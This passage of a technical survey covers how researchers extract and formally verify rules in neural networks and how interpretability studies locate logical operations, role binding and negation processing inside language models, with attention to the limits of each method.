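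Prophecy then passes the rule with the highest support for a digit to Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples. For the digit 5, Marabou looks for an input that satisfies the condition but scores higher for some other digit. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the rule. Marabou searches only inputs whose pixels and layer activations stay within the ranges found among the supporting training images. This region contains far more images than any dataset, including many that nobody would recognise as a digit. The proof guarantees that the network labels every image there that satisfies the condition as a 5, whether or not the image shows one.

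Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds, but that rule concerns the ten-neuron layer, which has one neuron per digit. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and caps eight of the other nine at 1,778.3 or less. If these neurons hold the scores that the network compares, as their number and position suggest, the rule already guarantees that 5 outscores those eight digits, and Marabou only had to rule out 9, whose neuron is capped at 2,664. The rule for 2, which concerns the earlier layer, is more informative and was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou showed that no input in the region gets a label from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

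When a proof fails, Prophecy tries again on a smaller region. It picks one supporting image and considers only inputs that produce exactly the same activations in the chosen layer. If that proof fails too, it also fixes the pixels, leaving a single image. This last proof always succeeds because the network's label for that image is already known. Proving the rule for inputs with identical activations also adds little, because in an ordinary feedforward network the later layers receive only those activations and so must give the same output. How informative a successful proof is therefore depends on the region it covers.

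Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They looked for rules that predict when CLIP labels cars and trucks correctly, using 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images. CLIP was correct on all 277 training images that met their rule for correct answers, but on only 67.0% of the test images that met it (the rule's precision). The reported percentages imply that CLIP labeled 100 of the 149 test images correctly, or 67.1%, so the rule did no better than assuming that CLIP is always right. With so many activations to choose from, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate a few hundred images by chance.

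### NeuroLogic

With NeuroLogic, Geng and colleagues try to extract a broader set of rules that covers all of a network's categories and, where possible, uses terms people understand. For each category, NeuroLogic selects neurons that contribute strongly to the network's answer. It gives each neuron the threshold that best separates images of that category from the others. Each neuron then provides a true-or-false condition, such as "Neuron 7 is above its threshold." NeuroLogic records every combination of true and false conditions that occurs for images in the category and joins these combinations with OR.

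| Network | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Combinations per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer digit classifier, 256 neurons per layer | 97.64% (test images) | 89.38% (test images) | 1,636.5 on average |
| ResNet50, classifying photographs | 76.13% | 71.27% | 236 on average |

These accuracies set an upper limit on fidelity, though they don't measure it directly. For at least 8.26% of the digit test images, the network was right and the rules did not give the right answer. The rules may have abstained in some of these cases, since they give no answer when an image matches several categories. An image with a new combination of conditions also matches nothing, so the rules are partly a list of patterns seen in training. That list has more than 16,000 combinations for ten digits, which is too many for a person to read.

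To find out what a ResNet condition responds to, Geng and colleagues masked the region of a photograph where the neuron was most active. If the condition became false, they treated the region as its cause, and people then named what such regions had in common. One resulting rule, "nose AND ears AND legs → English springer", covered all 892 images of that dog breed. Another, "tires AND truck body AND truck head → garbage truck", covered 779 of 904 garbage truck images. These figures don't show how many images of other categories also satisfy the rules.

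The names given to the conditions are the weakest part of the method. Geng and colleagues describe condition 1196 in one passage as responding to a garbage truck's surroundings, such as the road, and in another as responding to the truck's body. A network that relied on the road would be using a shortcut, so whether the rule looks sensible depends on the name. Making the digit rules more readable also reduced accuracy, which fell to 83.44% when Geng and colleagues replaced the neurons' conditions with simple matching of pixels against templates.

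### What it takes to prove a rule

Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample to a rule, but showing that none exists is much harder. Wurm proved that deciding whether a set of extracted rules holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true.

His proof turns a formula into a network. The formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. For each clause, the network computes a value c that reaches 1 only if the clause is true. The output neuron is a larger version of the AND gate described earlier, ReLU(c1 + … + cq − (q − 1)) for q clauses. For inputs between 0 and 1, it reaches 1 only if the formula can be true. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula can't be true. A method that checked every such rule quickly would also quickly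 solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Rules are hard to prove because there are so many cases to check. Once we know which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear formula and the rule is easy to check. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Wurm's result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out quick proofs for particular networks. In a small region of inputs, many neurons never switch, so a solver can skip the patterns that cannot occur.

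Most verifiers avoid listing patterns by calculating bounds on the output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2 and then y1 + y2. The result is 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each value puts y1 and y2 between −2 and 2, and therefore their sum between −4 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 3, so the verifier returns "unknown". A *complete* verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation, which can take exponentially long.

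The annual verification competition gives an idea of the sizes that researchers attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list tasks including these:

| Network | Parameters | Size of input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 numbers |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 numbers |
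| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 numbers |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 numbers |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | about 150,000 numbers |

A network's presence on the list does not mean that anyone has proved its properties, because a tool that runs out of time on a task just scores nothing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did obtain a complete proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. Parameter counts can also be misleading, because the size of the input region matters as much. For example, some VGG16 tasks let only one pixel vary. Small networks with few inputs, such as those for collision avoidance or drug dosing, suit proofs over wide ranges best.

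The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their tasks allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. A language model with 14 billion parameters is about 180,000 times as large as these transformers. The sentence task avoids the problem of size by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes them as input. The proof therefore does not cover errors in how the language model represents a dangerous sentence.

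Verifiers are improving, and AI now helps write them. Webbe and Bak built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with Claude Code. Better tools make more networks practical to check, but Wurm's worst case remains. A proof also may not hold for the running program, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to a boundary can change with the details of the calculation.

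### Rules that the data never stated

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) used a verifier to test whether networks trained only on labelled images obey sensible constraints. For clothing, the correct category had to score higher than every kind of footwear, and vice versa. For photographs of dice, the network had to report exactly one number from each pair of opposite faces (an XOR). For handwritten digits, the correct digit had to score highest. Each constraint had to hold for every image within a small distance of a test image.

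They then trained networks with an added penalty for breaking the constraint, using a new method of turning logic into a numerical loss.

| Constraint | Accuracy, data only | Proved, data only | Accuracy, with penalty | Proved, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | 87.4% | 19.0% | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| Opposite faces of dice | 83.8% | 6.2% | 82.5% | 14.7% |
| Digits stay recognisable | 97.6% | 0% | 96.1% | 46.0% |

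Few of the data-only cases were undecided, at most 5.6% on average, so in most cases the verifier found an actual violation. The violations involve altered images, sometimes chosen by the solver because they break the rule, so they don't mean that these networks routinely mistake shirts for shoes. But the results show that a network can be much less reliable over even a small region than its ordinary accuracy suggests. Training with the constraint helped a great deal with clothing but only slightly with dice.

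The same experiments show that failing to find violations is weaker evidence than proving there are none. With an older penalty called DL2, an automated attack found no violation of the clothing constraint for 99.8% of test images. On a sample of those images, the verifier proved the constraint for only 31.0%, found violations for about a third, and left 36.6% undecided. The attack had missed almost all of the violations that the verifier found.

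### Checking each answer instead

If it is too hard to prove that a whole network follows the rules, an ordinary program can check each answer before anyone uses it. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that this should be standard when people can state the rules exactly, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. In their design, the program reports where an answer breaks a rule (for example, two cells in a Sudoku row contain 5), and the network tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional solver takes over. Every answer that reaches the user therefore obeys the rules, even if the network is unreliable.

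Their main evidence also comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a network with a built-in layer for learning logical constraints, solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. A newer network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles when it sampled 4,096 answers for each and took a vote. High accuracy on familiar puzzles was therefore no basis for trusting an answer to a sparser one, even though the rules were the same. These failures do not show that the networks had learned the wrong rules, because puzzles with fewer digits also require more search.

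Kong and colleagues consider the objection that larger models will eventually make checks unnecessary. They reply that GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved only 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants, but that result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their other reply will hold up better as models improve. Even if a model is right 99.99% of the time, its users can't tell from that which answers are wrong, whereas checking a Sudoku grid takes less than a microsecond. They say their position would be refuted if a purely neural system broke the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on an agreed test with unfamiliar puzzles. Such a result would undermine their claim about how badly networks fail, but it still wouldn't guarantee that any particular answer was correct.

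Another objection is that language models can already call solvers and checkers. Kong and colleagues agree that this can work, but a model may skip the call, translate the problem wrongly or ignore the result, so they want the check to be outside the model's control. They reject a second neural network as the final judge because it can approve wrong answers too. A network may translate an informal argument for the proof checker Lean, but Lean can verify only the translation.

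The most serious limitation is that many real tasks have no complete set of rules to check. Kong and colleagues suggest checking what can be stated, such as the number of bonds an atom can form, and leaving a drug's toxicity to a network's prediction. This is useful, but the guarantee then excludes toxicity, which matters most to a patient. If a hospital could write down the complete rule for its alarm, it could run that rule directly without a network. External checks are most valuable for problems like Sudoku and scheduling, where the rules are known but solutions are hard to find.

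Some of the examples that Kong and colleagues cite also fall short of a guarantee. In one, GPT-4's success rate on programming problems rose from 80% to 91% when it revised its code using tests it had written itself. Passing those tests shows only that the program works on the cases tested. They also cite NeurASP for satisfying every Sudoku constraint, but it uses a network to read the digits before a conventional solver fills the grid. If the network misreads a 1 as a 7, the solver may return a valid grid for a different puzzle.

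## Interventions on logical computation inside language models

Formal verification does not yet scale to language models, so researchers use ablation and activation patching to look for AND and OR operations inside them. These experiments can identify causes inside the model, which masking the input cannot do, but they cover only the prompts tested.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Each attention head or feedforward layer in a language model passes its output to later components. Researchers search for circuits, the few connections that matter for a task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies these connections by how the receiving component combines its inputs. In an AND gate, the receiver has an effect only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount.

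Researchers use two experiments to distinguish the gates. Both use an original text and an altered version with a different correct answer. In a *removal* experiment, they run the model on the original text and replace one activation with its value from the altered text. In a *restoration* experiment, they run the model on the altered text and put back one activation from the original.

Hang Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer in which two heads, A1 and A2, feed one receiver. Each head outputs 1 when present and 0 when removed, except that A2 outputs 1.5 in the ADDER. The receiver applies a function to x, the sum of the two outputs.

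| Gate | Function | Both present | Only A1 | Only A2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Removing either head stops the AND gate from working but doesn't affect the OR gate. Restoring one head when both are missing reactivates the OR gate but not the AND gate. Both interventions change the ADDER gate's output. So a connection that matters only under removal belongs to an AND gate, and one that matters only under restoration belongs to an OR gate.

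Most circuit searches use removal alone, so they miss backup paths. The ACDC method tests connections one at a time and permanently drops any that seem to make little difference. In the OR gate, it drops A1 because A2 still works, then keeps A2 because nothing else is left. If it had tested A2 first, it would have kept A1. The EAP method estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place, so it finds neither. A circuit with only one of the two paths still reproduces the model's output, so nothing appears to be missing. But disabling that circuit would not stop the behaviour, because the other path would still produce it.

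Hang Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and should name Mary. On this and two other tasks, disabling circuits found with both experiments did more damage than disabling circuits of the same size found by removal alone. They also cut one or two connections to the same receiver. Cutting one did about as much damage as cutting two for AND gates, but cutting two did much more for ADDER gates. Cutting one OR connection did little, but this partly follows from the definition, since a connection counted as OR only if the removal search had not selected it.

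The proportions of the three gates depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, EAP found few OR connections, and EdgePruning found few AND or OR connections. EdgePruning favours connections with large individual effects, so it is more likely to miss AND gates, whose inputs share one effect. The balance between AND and OR under ACDC may also be partly an artefact. The researchers aimed for removal and restoration circuits of equal size, and two circuits of equal size must each have the same number of connections that are missing from the other. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how much of GPT-2 works by AND or OR.

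In the circuit for the Mary and John task, AND gates mostly joined attention heads with different functions, such as one that detects a repeated word and one that tracks the previous word. OR gates mostly joined heads that did the same job and could replace each other.

A gate of this kind describes which internal signals a component needs, but not what they stand for or whether combining them gives the right answer, so it is not yet a rule about the world. The faulty hospital alarm, ReLU(f + s − 1), passes both tests for an AND gate perfectly but still raises false alarms for vaccinated patients. An OR gate between two backup heads can also be part of a computation that has nothing to do with "or".

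Even the type of gate can change with the size of the signals. If each head in the AND example outputs 2 instead of 1, the receiving neuron outputs ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 with both heads present and ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 with only one. Removing either head now changes the output, and so does restoring either one alone, so the same neuron counts as an ADDER.

### A circuit for one-step problems

To connect components with a rule stated in the prompt, researchers have to vary the rule, the facts or the question and see which components respond. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) does this with problems that contain two rules, three facts and a question. For example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the question asks for the truth value of C. After several worked examples, the model has to write a short proof that begins with the relevant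 fact, "A is true". To get the first letter right, it has to find the right rule, check the facts and choose the fact that determines the answer. The researchers therefore examined the model just before it wrote that letter.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. On problems with "or", Mistral-7B was right about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Both did worse with "and", so the analysis of these two models covers only "or". Gemma-2-27B was right 86% of the time on problems with either word.

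To find the relevant heads, Hong and colleagues changed only the question, from C to E, so that the correct first letter became D instead of A. They then copied each head's output from the changed run into the original run. The heads that pushed the answer towards D fell into four families, shown here for Gemma-2-9B.

| Family | What a typical head does | Score without this family |
|---|---|---|
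| Rule-locating | Puts over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the rule in question | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | Carries information about that rule to the position where the answer begins | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | Puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence with the relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | Puts about 80% of its attention on the correct first letter | −1.11 |

Hong and colleagues tested whether 13 heads from the four families are enough to produce the model's preference for the correct letter. They let these heads respond to the original question and fixed every other head at its value from the changed run. A score of 1 is the model's normal preference, and fixing every head gave a score of −1. With the 13 heads free, the score was 0.94. Leaving out any one family removed most or all of the preference.

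The two prompts had the same rules and facts, and the intervention covered only attention heads from the question onwards. The test therefore shows that the 13 heads are enough to carry the effect of the question, but not that they are enough to read the rules and facts. The feedforward layers also ran normally throughout.

Hong and colleagues also tested what the rule-locating heads do. An attention head finds information by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. The researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and copied the keys from the swapped prompt into the original. Doing this for the rule-locating heads strongly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. The copied keys directed these heads to where the right rule was in the swapped prompt. The heads must therefore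 find the rule by its content, because a head that always read the same position would not have been affected.

The circuit in the smaller models might not represent the meaning of "or", because in the example above, a model could find the right first letter by looking for a true fact about the rule's conditions. Gemma-2-27B provides more direct evidence, as it has additional heads that focus on the words "and" and "or". When the researchers changed one word to the other and copied over these heads' activations, the model's preference shifted strongly. However, they only partly analyzed this model.

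All three models did little with the rules and facts until the question appeared. Three-layer transformers that Hong and colleagues trained specifically on these problems began working out the answer earlier and mixed the steps together. These small models were almost always right, while the large ones, which followed a clear sequence of steps, were wrong on 14% to 30% of problems. A circuit that is easy to understand can therefore still be unreliable.

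### Eleven rules in four models

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of logic in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their 20,000 problems cover 11 laws, including De Morgan's laws and the law that "A and not A" is always false. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, gives an expression such as "not A or not B", and asks for its value. The model must answer "True" or "False" immediately. About half the problems require working out an intermediate value first.

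The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time. This did the most damage in the early layers for the facts, in the middle layers for the expression, and in the late layers for the query. The stages overlapped, but their order was the same in all four models, whether the facts came before or after the expression.

Activation patching showed that, when the facts came first, the most influential position in the early layers was the truth value in a fact. In the middle layers it was the end of the expression, and in the late layers it was the end of the query. On harder problems, the truth values in the facts kept more of their influence in the late layers.

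Each problem has a flipped version with the opposite answer, usually made by changing the facts. For example, if A is true and B changes from false to true, "not A or not B" becomes false. The models got both versions right much less often than they got the original right.

| Model | Facts first: original right | Facts first: both right | Expression first: original right | Expression first: both right |
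|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 60.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

A model that guessed at random would get both versions right 25% of the time, and one that always said "True" would never do so. When Qwen3-8B failed, it nearly always gave the same answer to both versions, although the change in facts should have changed the answer. With the facts first, it answered 88.2% of the flipped versions correctly, so it must have got both versions wrong in only about 0.3% of pairs and exactly one wrong in about 24%. Because the correct answers are opposite, getting exactly one wrong means giving the same answer twice. With the expression first, it did this in about 46% of pairs.

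Accuracy also varied widely between laws. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B was right on 100% of problems based on De Morgan's laws but on only 54.1% of those based on contradictions. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 80.4% and 64.0%. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected this kind of unevenness from networks.

Danchun Chen and colleagues studied the mechanism only on pairs where the model got both versions right. For Mistral with the facts first, this was 7,022 of the 20,000 pairs. Their findings therefore describe what happens when these models succeed. If the same stages also occur when the models fail, the stages do not explain why an answer is right.

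The researchers also sorted important heads into three groups: those that mark boundaries between parts of the prompt, those that move information within a part, and those that retrieve facts. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, disabling leading heads from all three groups cut accuracy from 94.8% to as low as 53.0%, while disabling heads outside the groups had almost no effect. But the researchers had selected the heads partly because disabling them hurt performance, so this comparison is stronger evidence that the heads matter than that their labels are correct. The groups were also less distinct in the other model families. In Llama, disabling any of the three groups lowered accuracy to about the same level, and in Mistral, disabling heads outside the groups also hurt performance badly.

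The experiments show when the feedforward layers matter, but not what they compute. In particular, the experiments do not identify the step that turns the truth values of A and B into the value of "not A or not B".

### Storing which item fills which role

To apply a rule, a model has to keep track of the role each part of a statement plays. "All painters are gamblers" does not imply "All gamblers are painters", even though both use the same words. Suppose the vector for "painters" is (1, 2) and the vector for "gamblers" is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) for both sentences, so the sum does not record which group is said to include the other.

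In 1987 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the *tensor product representation*. It treats each item as a filler and each position in the structure as a role, and gives both a vector. The tensor product multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which produces a grid of numbers. The grids for all the pairs are then added together. With (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the predicate role, the two sentences give different grids:

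| Sentence | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| All painters are gamblers | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| All gamblers are painters | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The first column holds the subject and the second holds the predicate. Other role vectors would spread this information over the whole grid, but a simple calculation could still recover it if the role vectors were linearly independent.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks, which nobody designed to work this way, store information in this form. Their formula for a network's activations is

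W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a filler vector, each r is a role vector, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's own coordinates. The researchers choose the roles, then fit the vectors, W and b to the network's activations. To test the formula, they replace the activations with its output and let the network continue. If the answers stay correct, the formula has captured the information that the rest of the network needs.

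The replacement can fail. In small networks that manipulate lists of letters, a formula that used each letter's position from both ends as its role worked well. A formula that used the neighbouring letters as roles did worse, although it had 729 possible roles instead of 21, so the good results do not come merely from having many adjustable numbers.

The main experiments used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's activations in every layer, at every position where they varied between problems. The logic task consisted of syllogisms. For example, from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", it follows that no gamblers are polite agents. The model had to pick the first valid conclusion from a list of four.

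GPT-OSS answered 76% of the syllogisms correctly, its lowest score on the six tasks. With the best choice of roles, the replacement's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. Each position had to store information about earlier words as well as its own word. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "subject noun of the second premise".

Storing the structure of a syllogism does not ensure that the model draws a valid conclusion. The formula captures which word fills which role, but the model still gets about a quarter of the answers wrong. The formula also only adds up separate pairs. It has a term for "no" in the first premise and another for "all" in the second, but none for the two together, although the valid conclusion depends on the combination. The model must therefore combine them later, as it produces its answer. McCoy and colleagues leave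 open how networks build these representations and how later components use them.

The formula also lets the researchers edit part of a representation. To replace "spy" with "astronaut" as the subject of a sentence, they subtract the vector for "spy as subject" and add the one for "astronaut as subject" wherever the formula predicts that the model stores this information. In an arithmetic example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. In a task where the model changed sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit in the six tasks was 90.3%.

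Finally, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the formula, such as a particular noun in a particular role. In most cases, the formula still predicted the activations for those combinations well enough for the network to use the predicted activations. Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception. The successful predictions suggest that the network builds its representations from separate fillers and roles instead of storing each combination independently.

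This is evidence of systematic storage but not of systematic behaviour, because the network had trained on the combinations that the researchers withheld from the formula. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly representations only for the combinations it covers. They point out that networks often do badly on other combinations. For example, networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

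They conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them. Smolensky calls this intermediate position limitivism. It avoids the choice Fodor and Pylyshyn offered, in which networks either implement symbols or fail to explain systematic thought. It also fits the results of the edits, which usually worked but sometimes failed, and those failures matter most to anyone who needs a rule to hold every time.

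### Causal explanations that fit almost any network

A more general objection is that researchers could find almost any algorithm in almost any network if their method were flexible enough. The debate centres on *causal abstraction*, which defines precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm contains a variable for "A and B". A researcher runs the algorithm on one input, replaces the variable with its value from another input, and records the output. The researcher then makes the matching change inside the network. If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

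The matching variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train an *alignment map* to find it. The map converts the activations into new coordinates, one or more of which represent the variable. Researchers change those coordinates and convert the result back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, every network can be matched to every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One of these is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible map can then do the logical computation itself by identifying the input from the activations, computing the algorithm's variable, and producing new activations that lead to the required output.

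Their experiments confirmed the problem. Using nonlinear maps, they perfectly matched an algorithm for the Mary and John task to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it to small trained models that could not do the task. As training progressed, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one, using maps of equal complexity, is therefore more informative than a high score alone.

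Philosophers have faced a similar problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the "triviality" arguments of Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that naive definitions of computation would count ordinary physical objects as running programs. A common reply was that the object's parts must also have the right causal relationships. The proof by Sutter and colleagues suggests that even causal tests are not enough if any translation between the object and the program is allowed.

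The usual answer is to allow only linear maps, which the proof does not cover. They can rotate, stretch and mix the activations but cannot perform a complicated computation. This restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, though there is evidence that some information is stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since linear maps may miss real variables, while unrestricted maps can find ones that do not exist.

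Linear maps can also be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose its value, g, is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". Another number, n, controls the verb. The model writes "is" when n is below zero and "are" when n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 in each case.

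A linear map can replace g and n with their sum and difference. For "the man" the sum is −3 and the difference is −1, while for "the woman" the sum is 1. If a researcher copies the sum from "the woman" into the run on "the man" and keeps the difference at −1, converting back gives g = 0 and n = 1. The verb changes from "is" to "are" because the map has used the idle neuron to change n, but it looks as if the subject's gender controlled the verb. The 2026 paper calls this a parasite feature and reports such features in real models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

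In 2024 Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions could produce the right behaviour through directions that are normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not necessarily a problem. In a parasite feature, by contrast, the direction that changes the output is active in normal use, and the mistake is linking it to an unrelated direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient.

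The objection does not apply to the work on gates, on the four families of heads or on the 11 laws. The researchers intervened on components or positions that they did not need a trained map to find, so no map could have done the reasoning for the model. They may still have misinterpreted what a component does. McCoy and colleagues did use a fitted formula, but they fitted it to the network's activations, not to the outcome of the edits. They also tested it on artificial models that they had built without systematic links between fillers and roles, and it failed on combinations left out of the fitting, as it should.

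## Negation in language models

Researchers have found components that process negation in several language models, and have measured how often such models get negated questions wrong. Negation is therefore a good case for testing whether finding a mechanism is a reason to rely on it.

### Why "not" is hard

A language model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. It can make many predictions by adding up what different words in the prompt contribute to these scores. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The Colosseum is in the country of". "Colosseum" raises the scores of words connected with Italy, "country" raises the scores of countries, and "Italy" gets the highest total. "Not" works differently, because it has no content of its own that points to an answer and has to change what another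 phrase contributes.

For example, "not" has to switch the model's preference from "frog" to "dog" when it comes before "amphibian", and from "dog" to "frog" when it comes before "mammal". Adding the same amount to a score cannot do both. This is the XOR problem again, so the model has to combine "not" with the phrase in a nonlinear step.

Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a language model could handle negation in a phrase such as "an animal that is not an amphibian". Under *suppression*, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under *construction*, it first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of suitable answers such as mammals. Researchers studying circuits had earlier favoured suppression because they had found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to.

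Early tests suggested that language models did not handle negation reliably. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) tested GPT-3 and similar models on opposite instructions, such as to give the correct or the incorrect answer to a question. Larger models did better on the original instructions but worse on the negated ones, so the average of the two scores stayed near 50%, as if the models treated both instructions the same way. Even the best method tested scored 31.3 points below a group of three 13-year-olds.

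Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, tested negation in context and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. However, *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) reports that several models, including a large version of BERT, had looked sensitive to negation in Gubelmann and Handschuh's test but failed added control tests.

### Moving the right way but not far enough

Zhou and colleagues made 648 pairs of prompts by putting 162 questions into four templates each. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should continue with "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should continue with "dog". They tested six open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, which had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. A model was correct if it gave the right answer a higher score than the other answer.

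| Model | Correct without "not" | Correct with "not" | Preference moves the right way | Correct with "not", late attention ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

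The third column of figures compares the two prompts in a pair and counts any shift in the right direction as a pass. If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points without "not" and by 1 point with it, the pair passes, even though the model still answers "frog". This test is lenient, but scores that shifted at random would pass only half the time, so "not" clearly has an effect inside these models.

Zhou and colleagues argue that an accuracy near 50% comes from a bias towards the familiar answer rather than from guessing. They attribute this bias to attention heads in the middle and late layers, which they call *shortcut attention heads*. Given "amphibian", these heads promote words that often appear near it, such as "frog", whether or not the phrase is negated.

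To test this, the researchers ablated every attention head from a chosen layer onwards by letting it attend only to the first token and the current one, which stopped it from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, while accuracy on the other prompts stayed close to normal. The table shows results for the best starting layer, which the researchers picked using the same prompts. Even with that layer, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads explain only part of the problem.

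The bias seems to arise early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages and found that its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off.

### Evidence for construction

Zhou and colleagues traced the successful part of the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect almost perfectly from the activations at that position whether the phrase was negated. Attention in the middle layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt. In Llama, which has 32 layers, ablating attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while ablating it around layer 17 increased accuracy.

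The researchers used the *logit lens* to find out what information the middle layers carry. This technique treats a component's output as if it were the model's final vector and calculates which words that output would promote or suppress. The middle layers promoted "solid" when the prompt negated "gas", "America" when it said "not in Asia", and "inland" when it said "not located near the ocean".

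Another language model then searched every example for such words among the ten that each attention layer from 10 to 18 promoted most. In more than 80% of examples, it found at least one word related to the negated phrase's opposite. A similar search among the most suppressed words found a word related to the phrase itself in more than 30% of examples. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14, where ablation did the most damage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms, but mainly construction.

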